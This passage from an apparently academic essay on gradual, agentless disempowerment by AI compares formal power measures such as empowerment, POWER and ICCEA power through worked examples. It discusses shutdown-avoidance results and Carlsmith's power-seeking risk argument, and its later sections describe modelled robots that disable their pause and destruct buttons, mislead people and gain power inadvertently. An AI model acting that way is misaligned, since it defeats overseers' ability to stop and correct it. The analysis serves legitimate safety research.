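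The two papers disagree most about timing. People who organise while states still need human soldiers and taxpayers have the influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe, but they may have none if they wait until states no longer need them. Jedlička has a reason to expect early action, because people can respond to what they expect AI to do before it does it. He calls it a *social singularity* when such responses become strong enough to redirect the development of AI. A prediction of disempowerment could then help prevent it, much as a prediction of a bank's failure can help cause that failure. The word "singularity" may overstate how sudden this would be, since people can also change course through ordinary legislation.

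### People who benefit

Jedlička also describes people who would want the process to continue. The employees of AI companies, their suppliers and the investors who finance them depend on the industry growing. He imagines them forming an "AI-loyalist" bloc that defends the industry against workers who have lost their jobs or their autonomy. He argues that the largest technology companies, and the banks, research organisations and agencies that support them, already have great influence over government.

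Lukes would probably think chief executives were the right people to study. A chief executive who says that a rival will automate if she doesn't makes the same excuse as Steinbeck's driver, but she has far more influence over the result. Hayward could reply that a researcher who studied only chief executives would miss the junior accountant whose pension is invested in AI companies. He may never have lobbied anyone, but he stands to lose money if the government slows the industry down.

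That some people benefit from the loss doesn't show that anyone directed it. The suburban families who left the old cities gained from better schools without planning the housing shortage. To count the AI scenario as people taking power, one would have to show that some beneficiaries could have stopped it or worked together to keep it going. Jedlička's bloc would meet this condition if it organised, but so far he has imagined the bloc rather than documented it.

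### Facts and levels of description

People who disagree only about the level of description should expect the same events and recommend the same tests. Critch's two explanations of the Production Web meet this requirement. Someone who lists every company's decisions and someone who cites competitive pressure can agree on everything that happened, so neither has to be wrong. Which remedy would work, however, is a question of fact. If boards with better intentions would have kept control under the same pressure, an explanation that cites only pressure leaves out something important. If those boards would have lost their companies to less scrupulous rivals, their intentions explain much less.

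Researchers can get evidence about this before any catastrophe. They could see whether managers in industries protected from competition keep more human checks on their software than managers in highly competitive ones. They could also study companies that keep these checks when their rivals drop them. If such companies keep their customers, Critch's control loop is weaker than his stories suggest.

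Whether Critch's drifting companies are "misaligned" is largely a matter of description, because he and Christiano can describe the same automated chief executive either way. The choice still affects where people put their effort. Under Christiano's description, engineers need to build software that follows its owners' wishes without constant supervision. Under Critch's, lawyers and diplomats would also have to help companies and countries agree on how much supervision to keep. If supervision became cheap enough that boards gained no advantage by dropping it, this part of the problem would disappear under both descriptions.

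Jedlička disagrees with Kulveit and colleagues mostly about facts, especially how strongly people would resist and how long their resistance would remain effective. They also make somewhat different kinds of claims. Kulveit and colleagues describe a mechanism that could operate and call it a substantial risk, whereas Jedlička judges their scenario as a forecast and finds it improbable. Both could be right, because a mechanism can be dangerous even if people will probably stop it.

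Shulman's claim that a few governments could stop the process is also an empirical claim, and it bears on whether the loss would be purely structural. If those governments could stop the process and chose not to, the injustice would be avoidable in McKeown's terms, even though none of them had planned it. Critch worried that each step would be too small to prompt their leaders to meet.

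## How formal measures assign power to an agent

Critch wrote about processes that no agent directs, but he also co-wrote the paper behind POWER, one of the best-known mathematical definitions of power. Like most measures that AI safety researchers use, POWER applies to one agent at a time. These measures describe "power to", and how they account for the bank, the neighbours and the law depends on where the modeller draws the boundary between the agent and its environment.

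### The agent and everything else

Most of these measures start from a *Markov decision process*, a simplified model of acting over time. It has a set of *states*, the situations that can occur, and a set of *actions* the agent can take. *Transition probabilities* give the chance of each next state, which depends only on the current state and action. A *reward* is a number that measures how good a state is for the agent, and a *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. A discount rate γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γᵗ.

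Suppose a weaver can carry on at her old wage or ask for a raise, and three requests in ten succeed. The model contains the number 0.3 but not the reason for it. The mill owner may consider each request and refuse most of them, or a clerk may draw lots. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, write out this step for a person h who shares her surroundings with a robot r:

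p(s′ | s, a_h) = Σ π_r(a_r | s) · P(s′ | s, a_h, a_r)

Here P is the probability of the next state s′ when the person takes action a_h and the robot takes action a_r, and π_r is the probability that the robot takes a_r in state s. Summing over the robot's possible actions removes them from the left-hand side, which describes only what tends to follow when the person acts. The same sum can be used for a mill owner.

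By Lukes's standard, the owner has power over the weaver and the lottery doesn't, but the model with the weaver as agent is identical in both cases. To find the owner's power, a modeller must do a second calculation with the owner as agent and the weaver as part of his environment. The mathematics also doesn't determine what can be an agent. A firm, a thermostat or a norm circle can fill the role once someone lists its actions, so the modeller must decide beforehand whether it can choose between them.

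### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment* (2005), were looking for a single quantity that any organism would do well to increase. They thought that sugar gives a bacterium options, as social status does for a chimpanzee and money does for a person. Counting an agent's possible actions doesn't measure its options well, because different actions can have the same result and one action can have several possible results.

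They therefore treated acting as sending a message. The agent's actions are the signal sent, and what its sensors register later is the signal received. *Mutual information* measures, in bits, how much the received signal reveals on average about the signal sent:

I(A; S) = Σ p(a) p(s | a) log₂ [p(s | a) / p(s)]

Empowerment is the largest value this can take over all the ways of choosing actions, which information theorists call the *capacity* of the channel from actions to sensors:

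empowerment = max I(A; S), over all distributions p(a)

For *n-step* empowerment, A is a sequence of n actions and S is what the sensors register after the last one. If two buttons reliably produce two different results, empowerment is 1 bit. If each button produces the other's result one time in ten, empowerment falls to about 0.53 bits. If both buttons always produce the same result, empowerment is zero.

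The agent doesn't have to act in the way that achieves this maximum. *Empowerment* (2013), a later introduction with the same main title, points out that an agent trying to increase its empowerment will generally act differently. Empowerment is therefore a capacity in Isaac's sense, something an agent can have without exercising.

Klyubin and colleagues also chose to count only the results that the agent perceives. Turning a page with the left hand therefore has the same result as turning it with the right for someone who looks only at the page, but not for someone who can feel her hands. A neurosurgeon might notice that a patient can make a certain neuron fire, but if the patient never perceives the effect, it adds nothing to the patient's empowerment. By this definition, the families who left the old American cities had no empowerment over the schools they left behind, unless news of those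 schools reached them.

In the original model, the agent is a sensor and an actuator, and a variable R stands for the rest of the system, including the agent's own body and its surroundings. A landlord, a wage and a broken leg would all belong to R, and each would matter only through its effect on the link between the agent's actions and its later perceptions. Because that link changes with circumstances, *Why collective behaviours self-organize to criticality* distinguishes *context-free* empowerment, a single figure for the agent in general, from *context-dependent* empowerment, which is specific to a state of the world. Only context-dependent empowerment could show that a tenant had less power after a failed harvest than before it.

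Some later researchers count changes in the whole state of the world, whether or not the agent perceives them. The possible results then include other people's circumstances, but other people still don't act as agents in the calculation. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) notes that the single-agent formula does not extend directly to several agents who affect one another.

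### POWER

Empowerment doesn't measure whether the options are worth having. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) instead treat power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They represent a goal as a *reward function*, which gives every state a number. They take a distribution of reward functions, without assuming that the agent has any particular one, and average how well it could do under each.

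Let V*(s, γ) be the *optimal value* of state s, the largest total discounted reward the agent can expect if it starts there and acts as well as possible. Then

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

where R(s) is the reward in the current state and the average runs over the distribution of reward functions. Turner and colleagues subtract R(s) because the agent can't change where it already is. Without the factor (1 − γ)/γ, the total would grow without limit as γ approached 1. With it, POWER is on the same scale as the reward for a single step.

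Suppose the weaver must choose one of k mills and stay there permanently, and each mill's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. If she picks a mill with reward r, she receives r at every later step, for a discounted total of γr/(1 − γ). POWER multiplies this total by (1 − γ)/γ, which gives r. Since she picks the best mill, her POWER is the average value of the largest of the k rewards. The chance that all k are below x is xᵏ, so this average is k/(k + 1). Her one-step empowerment is log₂ k, because her k actions lead to k distinguishable results.

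| Mills to choose from | POWER | One-step empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 bits |
| 2 | 0.67 | 1 bit |
| 4 | 0.8 | 2 bits |
| 8 | 0.89 | 3 bits |

Each doubling of the number of mills adds a full bit of empowerment but less and less POWER, which can never exceed 1 here. With one mill, the weaver has no choice, but her POWER is still 0.5 because a job is on average halfway up the scale. Barry would have called that 0.5 luck. By his division, her POWER of 0.8 with four mills consists of 0.5 from luck and 0.3 from choosing.

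Distance also affects the two measures differently. If the four mills are two steps away along a single road, the weaver's one-step empowerment is zero and her two-step empowerment is 2 bits. With γ at 0.9, her POWER falls only from 0.8 to 0.77, because she spends one step on the road, with an average reward of 0.5, before she can choose.

Turner and colleagues say that one action *seeks more POWER* than another if the states it leads to have at least as much POWER on average. A weaver seeks more POWER by walking to a town with four mills than to a village with one, even if she is going to see her sister. The definition doesn't require an intention to gain power, whereas Little's account of exercising power requires a goal. It also doesn't require anyone else to lose power.

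Turner and colleagues' main result concerns agents that act optimally. When one action leads to a set of options that contains a copy of the options another action offers, most reward functions make the first action at least as good as the second. Many environments in which an agent can be shut down have this structure, because being shut down leaves only one future. Turner and colleagues expect later work to extend the theory from optimal policies to the policies that real systems learn. POWER also depends on the chosen distribution of goals, so if the only goal considered is to be shut down, being shut down has the greatest POWER.

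The agent in this model is whatever chooses the actions, and everything else is in the transition probabilities. Turner and colleagues introduce their theory with the worry that AI systems might gain power over humans, but their basic model doesn't include humans as agents. A person who can switch the system off appears as a probability of moving to the "off" state, and a law against switching it off would appear as a lower probability. Later work adapts their measure, POWER, to several players.

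### Counting the goals a person can reach

Researchers defined POWER with AI systems in mind. More recent measures apply similar ideas to people, so that an AI system could try to preserve or increase human power. In Heitzig and Potham's *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), a robot interacts with several humans without knowing or trying to guess what any of them wants. It uses a model of the world to estimate how many different goals each human could reach.

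They represent a goal as a set of states, such as all the states in which the weaver works at the mill by the river. Her ability to achieve it is the probability that she ends up in one of those states if that is what she wants. For each possible goal, the robot first estimates how she would pursue it. It supposes that she has fixed beliefs about how other people will behave, which reflect social norms, and that she expects the robot to do the worst thing it has not ruled out. Then it supposes that she sometimes acts from habit and otherwise tends to choose better actions without always finding the best one:

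chance of action a = ν × habit(a) + (1 − ν) × exp(βQ(a)) / Σ exp(βQ(b))

Q(a) is how well she thinks action a would serve her goal, ν is how often she acts from habit, and a larger β means she makes fewer mistakes. The sum runs over all actions b open to her.

The robot next calculates the probability V that she would actually succeed. Here it uses its own planned behaviour, not the worst case, and its own predictions of what other people will do, averaged over the goals they might have. Her power is

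W = log₂ Σ V(g)^ζ

where the sum runs over all her possible goals g. Heitzig and Potham call this *ICCEA power*, for "informationally and cognitively constrained effective autonomous" power. If she can be sure of reaching any one of k goals, W is log₂ k, the same as one-step empowerment in the mill example. They require ζ to be greater than 1, so that reliable options count for more than unreliable ones, and use ζ = 2 in their experiment.

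The pessimistic assumption about the robot has a large effect. Suppose a robot can cook or clean, and a person who never makes mistakes wants one or the other. If the robot labels two buttons and commits to obeying them, she can get either, so her power is log₂ 2, or 1 bit. If it cooks without asking, one goal is certain and the other impossible, which gives 0 bits. If it plans to obey two unlabelled buttons, she has to guess, and her power is log₂(¼ + ¼), or −1 bit. Unlabelled buttons score worse than no buttons because ζ = 2 penalises chance. Heitzig and Potham say they chose the pessimistic assumption to encourage the robot to make commitments, not because people really think this way, so their measure is meant partly to make a robot behave well as well as to describe human power.

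Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, keep the same basic formula but derive most of it from axioms. They now measure a person's ability to reach a goal as a discounted probability, so slower success counts for less. They allow any model of human behaviour that specifies how people act given their goals. They also require that every state belong to some goal, so individual power cannot fall below zero.

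One of their arguments for ζ = 2 is that it treats full control and no control symmetrically. If each of k outcomes happens with probability 1/k whatever the person does, and none of them has already occurred, ζ = 2 gives her a power of −log₂ k, whereas full control over the k outcomes would give her log₂ k. They suggest that one could interpret the negative value as a powerless person facing an all-powerful "nature". Lukes would deny that nature can have power, but the number scores only the person and doesn't depend on that interpretation.

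Because these measures count goals, they can give very different results from empowerment. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe a robot that can give a person one of two interfaces to use for three steps. The first is a board of seven switches that affect nothing she cares about. At each step she can flip one switch or do nothing, so there are 8³ = 512 possible histories and her empowerment is 9 bits. With the second, she can reach one of her four goals at one of the three steps or reach none, so there are 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 possible histories and her empowerment is 3.70 bits. A robot that maximised her empowerment would give her the switches, with which she could reach none of her goals.

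They also tested 1,000 random environments with 50 states each, counting every outcome as a possible goal so that no influence was useless. Even then, the rankings of states by empowerment and by individual power had an average correlation of only 0.58, where 1 would mean the same order.

A goal-based measure also has a weak point, its model of the person. In another of their examples, an interface gives people what they want nine times in ten. Somebody then rewires it so that each request delivers what a different request used to deliver. If people keep making the same requests, their power to reach their goals falls to zero. If they notice the change and swap their requests, they recover it. The robot's estimate of their power therefore depends on whether it expects them to notice.

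### Other people and later times

When the robot calculates one person's power under the 2025 and 2026 measures, it counts everyone else as part of her environment, along with itself, the laws and the weather. It then repeats the calculation for each of the others, with her as part of their environment.

In Cohen's locked room, the power a formal measure assigns to a prisoner depends heavily on what the model predicts the others will do. Suppose each prisoner has two possible goals, to be inside or to be outside, and is equally likely to have either. A prisoner can certainly stay inside, and she gets out with a probability of about 0.2 if everyone who wants to leave races for the door. Ignoring any discount for delay, her power is log₂(1 + 0.2²), or 0.06 bits, compared with 1 bit in a room whose door stays open. But if the model predicts that the other nine will never try to leave, each of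 the ten has 1 bit in the locked room too.

To combine the individual scores, Heitzig and Potham's 2026 version uses

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

where I is one person's power, the sum runs over all the people, and ξ is greater than zero. People with little power contribute most to the sum, so the surest way to raise P is to help them. The 2025 version ranks situations at a single moment in the same order. With ξ = 1, if two people have 1 bit each, taking one person's last choice away lowers P even if the other gains unlimited power.

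This protection is limited. If two other people start with 1 bit each, raising both of them to 3 bits makes up for taking away the first person's last choice. Heitzig and Potham prove that gains to k others who start at 1 bit can't make up for the loss if k is at most 2^ξ − 1. Protecting one person against gains to a thousand others therefore requires ξ to be about 10.

Their first axiom for this step, "Individualism", makes the power of a population at a given moment depend only on the power of its individual members. They stipulate this, and mention in a footnote that a modeller could instead let groups have collective goals and measure each group's power to achieve them. The goal "all ten of us get out" would then be impossible for the group in Cohen's room and easy for the group in the open room, whatever the model predicts about each prisoner. But someone would have to decide which groups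 to count, as Schmidt said of theories of collective unfreedom.

Adding up over time raises similar questions. The formula for long-term power is

L = −log₂ E[(Σ γ_r^(u−t) · 2^(−ηP(u)))^ρ]

where t is the present, the sum runs over the present and all later times u, and E is the average over possible futures. The robot's discount rate γ_r determines how much later power matters. A larger η makes it worse to concentrate power in some periods and leave little for others, and a larger ρ makes uncertain futures count for less. The 2025 version uses a simpler sum that has the same purpose but no separate ρ. In both versions the robot favours actions that lead to more long-term power but sometimes chooses others, because Heitzig and Potham expect their measure to miss some aspects of power and think that maximising it fully would be risky.

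Neither version represents institutions separately. Property law would affect the probability that someone who walks into a house is taken into custody, and a custom would affect what people do by habit or expect from one another. Heitzig and Potham also say that they have not investigated how one person can influence what others are able to achieve. So although the measure covers whole populations, it records how much the weaver and the owner can each do, but not that he has power over her.

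### What a robot would do

Heitzig and Potham's 2025 paper tested the idea in a small simulated grid, where a locked door separated a human from the square she wanted to reach. The robot didn't know which square that was, and treated every open square as a possible goal. In all five training runs it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This supports the claim that a robot can be helpful without guessing what someone wants. But the experiment included only one human, so it couldn't test how the measure handles several people who get in one another's way. The 2026 paper reports no experiments.

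Their other findings come from small models that they analysed mathematically. In one, a robot chooses how many options to offer a person. If she is seven times as likely to pick the option she wants as any particular other one, her power with ζ = 2 is highest with six options, at about 1.03 bits. It is 0.61 bits with two options and negative with fifty, because she then picks the wrong one so often. A robot maximising empowerment would instead offer as many options as it could.

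Another is about double-checking orders. Suppose a person gives the wrong order one time in ten and discounts each step of delay by 1 per cent. Under the 2025 formula, the robot would ask her to confirm twice before obeying, but under the 2026 formula it would ask only once. The 2025 formula discounted for delay only when the process had to start again, while the 2026 formula also counts the time taken by the first round of questions. Under the 2026 formula, her discounted chance of getting what she wants is 0.891 with no confirmation, 0.964 with one and 0.958 with two.

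A less reassuring result is that a robot acting to increase a person's power, as the formula defines it, may disable the buttons that stop it. If it has a pause button and a button that destroys it, it will usually leave the first working and disable the second, since a destroyed robot can never help anyone again. In one calculation, a person has 100 bits of power with the robot's help and 90 without, and the robot keeps the pause button working only if she would press it in fewer than about one step in eleven. Otherwise it disables both buttons.

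The robot might also give people false beliefs about one another if accurate beliefs would lead them to coordinate badly. Heitzig and Potham suggest a penalty that would discourage such lies. They think it is unclear whether effects like these are undesirable, because the robot would cause them only when doing so raises total human power as measured. But the formula may mismeasure the person's power, and she would then have no button to stop the robot.

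A robot could also gain power itself, because the formula counts only humans' power. It might do scientific research and share everything it found, some of which only a robot could understand. People could then do more, so their scores would rise, but the robot's abilities would grow faster. Heitzig and Potham call this "inadvertent power seeking" and say it is debatable whether it is a problem if people gain power too.

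## Do the formal measures rule out agentless disempowerment?

In Critch's scenario, companies take control away from people without any company planning it, whereas POWER and empowerment measure what a single agent can do. A critic could therefore object that these measures rule out agentless disempowerment by definition. The objection could rest on any of five premises: that only agents have power, that only agents can cause a loss of it, that one party's loss is another's gain, that people's goals and options stay fixed, and that a population's power is the sum of its members' power. A measure might include one of these premises without the others, so we have to check each separately.

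### Only agents have power

All the measures score only whatever fills the role of the agent, so the weaver's empowerment doesn't measure the power that a critical realist thinks the law of debt has.

The realist could respond by swapping the roles. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, define an agent as a rule that picks the next action, possibly at random, given everything that has happened so far. An environment is a rule that picks the next observation in the same way. Exchanging the words "action" and "observation" therefore turns every agent into an environment and every environment into an agent, so an environment has an empowerment too. Abel and colleagues prove that it equals the agent's *plasticity*, which measures how much the agent's observations influence its actions:

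plasticity = Σ I(O₁, …, Oᵢ; Aᵢ | A₁, …, Aᵢ₋₁)

Each term measures how much the observations up to step i reveal about the action at step i, beyond what the earlier actions reveal. Abel and colleagues give the example of two poker players, each of whom is the other's environment. A player with more chips can place more bets, which gives her more empowerment and her opponent more plasticity.

Suppose a landlord tosses a fair coin to decide whether his tenant may stay, and the tenant does as he is told. What the tenant hears determines what he does, so his plasticity is 1 bit, and so is the landlord's empowerment. Now suppose a law evicts every tenant who has missed a payment and spares every tenant who hasn't. What the tenant hears from the court follows from what he has already done, so hearing it adds no information. Abel and colleagues show that every agent has zero plasticity in an environment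 without randomness, because such an environment could not have turned out otherwise. The law therefore has no empowerment.

Lukes could accept this treatment of the law, since he too denies power to anything that couldn't have acted otherwise. But a lottery in the landlord's place would also score 1 bit, even though it makes no decisions. A realist would object instead that a rule courts always enforce constrains tenants more than one they enforce at random, yet gets a lower score. So swapping the roles gives structures power in a sense that neither Lukes nor the realist has in mind.

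Abel and colleagues also speculate that a system with inputs and outputs is an agent if and only if it has some plasticity and some empowerment. By that test the housing market would probably be an agent, because it responds to buyers and affects them, though the tenant still couldn't bargain with it. The test would only make it much easier to be an agent, without showing that anything other than agents has power.

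The agent–structure dispute hardly matters for agentless disempowerment, which is a loss of people's power, because both sides agree that people are agents. A measure that scores only people can show that their scores have fallen, and even that a structure leaves everybody powerless. Abel and colleagues prove that no agent has any empowerment in an environment that is unaffected by what agents do.

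### Only agents can cause a loss

Suppose the weaver can choose among four mills, but the river that drives them dries up and they close one at a time until one is left. Under the assumptions of the earlier mill example, her POWER falls from 0.8 to 0.5 and her one-step empowerment from 2 bits to zero. The model contains no agent except her. Both numbers would be the same if a rival had closed the mills, so neither measure assumes that an agent caused the loss.

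Some definitions of AI risk do assume an agent that seeks power. In 2022 the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith argued that power-seeking AI could cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, lists his premises. The first two are that people will be able to build AI systems that make plans, understand what gaining power would achieve, and outperform the best humans at tasks such as research and strategy, and that they will have strong incentives to do so. The third is that it will be much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to deploy. The remaining premises are that some deployed systems will seek power and cause more than a trillion dollars of damage, that some of this power-seeking will scale "in aggregate" until it permanently disempowers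 humanity, and that this will be an existential catastrophe.

The words "in aggregate" allow for many systems causing the loss together without any of them directing it. But each contributing system must still be a planner that tries to gain or keep power. If every system did what its owner asked, the premises about power-seeking would be false, however much control people lost. This limits the scope of Carlsmith's argument but isn't an error in it. It would be an error to infer that people can't lose power unless some AI system seeks it. Hadshar notes that some scholars treat interactions among many agents as a separate route to existential catastrophe, and cites work that Critch co-wrote.

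Some researchers name a source in advance because they want to know what one system contributed. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, simulated an AI assistant that helps one person, the user, in a small grid that also contains a bystander. They define the bystander's disempowerment as

D = J(reference) − J(trained)

J is the sum of the bystander's empowerment at each step, with later steps counting for less. Yang and colleagues measure empowerment by the information that the bystander's actual behaviour carries about the future, whereas Klyubin and colleagues took a maximum over all ways of acting. D compares J with a trained assistant to J with a reference assistant, which acted at random in Yang and colleagues' experiments. A positive D means that the bystander's actions make less difference with the trained assistant than with the reference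 assistant.

The assistant is therefore the source of the loss by definition, though it need not intend anything and its training never rewarded it for harming the bystander. Yang and colleagues generated 400 layouts, 100 for each of four kinds of assistant. The highest and lowest rates of bystander disempowerment both came from an assistant that could move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps. The bystander lost empowerment in 96 per cent of layouts when they trained this assistant to help the user reach the goals it inferred for her, and in 27 per cent when they trained it to increase her empowerment. They suspect that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise, which it could remove by freezing him.

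In one layout the bystander started in a corner behind a box, and the assistant never moved the box because the user's goal never appeared there. This counts as disempowerment because the measure compares the assistant with one acting at random, which would sometimes have moved the box. Compared with an assistant that did nothing, the bystander lost nothing. So whether an omission counts as a source of loss depends on the reference the analyst chooses, much as Lukes has to decide what a landlord or a president could reasonably have done.

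D can't capture a flood that ruins the grid whichever assistant is there, because the flood lowers both terms. An individualist can say that a measure of the assistant's contribution should ignore the flood. A structuralist can keep the formula but change what it compares, subtracting a resident's empowerment under a suburban ban on apartments from her empowerment when suburbs aren't allowed to impose one. The difference is how much the ban, which isn't an agent, contributes to the resident's loss.

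The formula has a more serious gap when several agents would each be enough to cause the loss. Suppose the only door out of a bystander's room has two locks, and two assistants each keep one shut. Removing either assistant leaves the door locked, so D is zero for both, although the bystander would gain one bit of empowerment if both were gone. Like Steinbeck's tractor driver, either assistant could argue that the loss would happen anyway. A researcher can recover the missing bit by comparing the pair with no assistants at all. With thousands of companies, she would have to decide which ones to consider together.

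*The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (Li and Dennis, 2023) defines one agent's power over another as the amount by which it could reduce the other's expected reward if it acted as harmfully as possible for one step. POWER and empowerment don't measure power over another agent. Li and Dennis designed their measure to help AI agents avoid relying too heavily on any one partner, as each worker on an assembly line relies on the others. It counts harm an agent could do, so a bank that has never evicted anybody can still have a high score.

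If an agent can't prevent a harm, Li and Dennis attribute none of it to that agent's power. In one of their examples, player 2 ends up with −10, −9 or −8 depending only on her own choice, so player 1 has no power over her, however badly she does. Lukes would agree, since nothing player 1 could have done would have helped. But then her poor prospects aren't attributed to anyone's power over her, and a researcher would have to look for their source in the rules of the game.

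In their experiments with more than two agents, Li and Dennis averaged the scores. In the invented city of 100,000 households that each pay $1,000 in tax, one family's departure would cost each remaining household about one cent a year if the budget stayed the same. Each family's power over a given neighbour is therefore about one cent, and so is the average. But if 30,000 families leave, each remaining household has to pay about $429 more. Adding up the 30,000 scores gives only about $300, because each score assumes that all the other families stay and share the cost. Li and Dennis leave the best way of combining scores to future work. An individualist can still explain the $429 increase by 30,000 decisions to move, but the increase isn't the sum of the power each family had over its neighbours.

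### One party's loss is another's gain

Coleman's measure divides a fixed total, so it makes this premise true by definition. The premise can fail for single-agent POWER, because the weaver's mills can close when the model contains nobody else to benefit. It is more plausible when a model contains several agents with opposed interests. In 2021 Jacob Stavrianos, working under Turner, extended POWER to such cases. He assumes that each player has a range of possible goals and follows some strategy. A player's POWER is the highest reward she could expect if the others kept to their strategies, averaged over her possible goals.

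Stavrianos applied this definition to *constant-sum* games, in which the players' rewards always add up to the same number c. He proved that

POWER₁ + POWER₂ + … + POWERₙ ≥ c

with equality only in a *Nash equilibrium*, where nobody could do better by changing only her own strategy. The proof is short. The most a player could get is at least as much as she actually gets, and what the players actually get adds up to c. Their POWERs therefore add up to at least c, and to exactly c only if everyone is already responding to the others as well as possible.

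In matching pennies, for example, Amy and Ben each show one side of a coin. Amy wins a dollar from Ben if the sides match, and he wins a dollar from her if they differ, so c is zero. If both are sure to show heads, Amy can win a dollar by showing heads and Ben could win one by switching to tails, so each has a POWER of 1. In equilibrium, both choose heads or tails with equal probability, and neither can expect to win anything. In general, if Amy shows heads with probability p and Ben with probability q, her POWER is |2q − 1| and his is |2p − 1|.

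| Amy's strategy | Ben's strategy | Amy's POWER | Ben's POWER | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always heads | Always heads | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Always heads | Random | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Random | Random | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each player's POWER depends only on how predictable the other is. When Ben starts choosing at random, Amy's POWER falls to zero and his own stays at 1. When Amy does the same, Ben's falls to zero too. Both have then lost 1 POWER and nobody has gained any, even though every dollar one player wins comes from the other. As Stavrianos puts it, when one player's strategy improves, the others lose the power to profit from that player's mistakes.

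An individualist can point out that an agent caused each loss, since Ben's change of strategy lowered Amy's POWER and hers lowered his. A structuralist can reply that neither of them directed the joint result, and that once they reach it, neither can change their own expected winnings by acting alone. The president of Steinbeck's bank would say he is in this position.

But Amy and Ben haven't necessarily been harmed. Ben used to lose a dollar a round and now breaks even. POWER in a game includes the ability to exploit other people's mistakes, so bad play can raise total POWER. A researcher who found that everyone's POWER had fallen would still need to ask what they could no longer do.

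Stavrianos suggests a general principle of "power-scarcity", that one player's gain in POWER tends to reduce another's, and expects it to become stronger as agents get smarter. His theorem supports this only for constant-sum games at or near equilibrium. In other games, every player can lose POWER at once. Suppose two friends want to meet after work, and by custom they both go to the river gate. If meeting is worth 1 to each of them and missing each other is worth 0, each has a POWER of 1. If the custom lapses and each picks the gate or the market by tossing a coin, each has a POWER of only 0.5, because neither can do better than an even chance of meeting.

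For the opposite extreme, in which all players have identical rewards, Stavrianos conjectures that their total POWER is as high as possible. The two friends in the example have identical rewards, but they reach this maximum only if they also coordinate.

An individualist will say that the custom consisted of what each friend expected of the other, and that they can restore it by talking. This seems right for two people, but if a whole town has stopped gathering at the river gate, no two residents can bring the crowd back by talking to each other. The end of the custom is then a source of everyone's loss, though the model represents it only as a change in how people behave.

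Abel and colleagues prove that an agent's empowerment (its power over its surroundings) and plasticity (their power over it) during the same period can't add up to more than a certain limit, so no agent can have the maximum of both. But the total isn't fixed, because both can be zero, as they would be for a prisoner if she and her guards ignored each other.

### Goals and options stay fixed

The measures can allow people's options to change. Heitzig and Potham let the available actions depend on the state of the world, so when a mill closes, the weaver has fewer of them. Changes in people's goals are more of a problem. Lukes thinks a dominating agent can lead people to want things that work against their interests, and the mortgage programme Hayward describes gave homeowners an interest in keeping their neighbourhoods segregated. A measure that takes people's wants as given may show no loss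 in such cases.

Suppose the weaver grew up beside the river mill, where her mother worked, and has never imagined working anywhere else. She values a job there between 0.9 and 1, and a job at any of the other three mills between 0 and 0.1. If a modeller uses these values, her POWER is 0.95 whether all four mills are open or only the river mill is. If the modeller instead spreads the values evenly between 0 and 1 for every mill, closing the other three reduces her POWER from 0.8 to 0.5.

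An individualist can therefore use the same broad range of goals before and after the closures. Heitzig and Potham similarly count possible goals, partly because people's actual goals change and outsiders can't reliably identify them. A weaver who comes to love the only mill left would still lose 2 bits of power by their formula.

A structuralist can reply that social structure also shapes the range of possible goals. Heitzig and Potham suggest deriving this range from the generic goals that large language models have learned, which would require no data about any particular person. But those models learn from what people have written, so in a valley where nobody has written about weavers owning a mill together, the range might omit that goal. Heitzig and Potham's rule that every state must belong to some goal reduces this risk, but only if the modeller has included a state in which the weavers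 own the mill.

They also propose a compromise in which the robot starts out ignorant of a person's goals and weights them by their likelihood as it learns. This would bring the difficulty back. With these weights and ζ = 2, the weaver's power would be log₂ Σ p(g)V(g)², where p(g) is the probability that she has goal g and V(g) is her chance of reaching it. With all four mills open, her power is zero. After three close, it is log₂ p(river mill). If the robot considers all four goals equally likely, she loses 2 bits. If it has learned that she wants the river mill with probability 0.97, she loses only 0.04 bits. The better the robot knows what her upbringing has taught her to want, the smaller the loss it measures when her other options close.

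Researchers could also try to measure the shaping of wants directly. Abel and colleagues say one could define plasticity by the influence of observations on an agent's internal state, or on the policy it chooses, instead of its actions. If a person's wants are part of her internal state, this measure would show how much her schooling, for example, had affected them. But if every child in the valley had the same schooling, the measure would be zero, for the same reason that a law without exceptions has no empowerment. A researcher would have to compare valleys with different schools.

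Stavrianos's article treats a reward function as if it specified an AI system's goal. Turner, who later added a warning to the article, thinks this misunderstands how AI works, because rewards during training mostly shape a system's behaviour gradually and don't specify its goals. POWER can still measure how well a system could do by a given standard, but the formal model leaves out the process that gives the system its actual goals, just as it leaves out the weaver's upbringing.

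Yang and colleagues also keep people's behaviour fixed. Their bystander follows a planned route to his goal and never changes his approach, however often the assistant gets in his way. They acknowledge that real people might adapt. Jedlička criticised theorists of gradual disempowerment for leaving out resistance, and a measure that leaves it out could overstate a loss that people would notice and undo. It could also understate a loss if people stop trying after meeting the same obstacle many times.

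### A population's power is the sum of its members' power

Yang and colleagues found that an assistant trained for the user alone disempowered the bystander in 106 of 110 layouts. As a simple remedy, they tried training the assistant to increase the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. This increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of those layouts and made no significant difference in the others, but it reduced the user's reward. They gave both people equal weight and say there is no obvious way to choose better weights.

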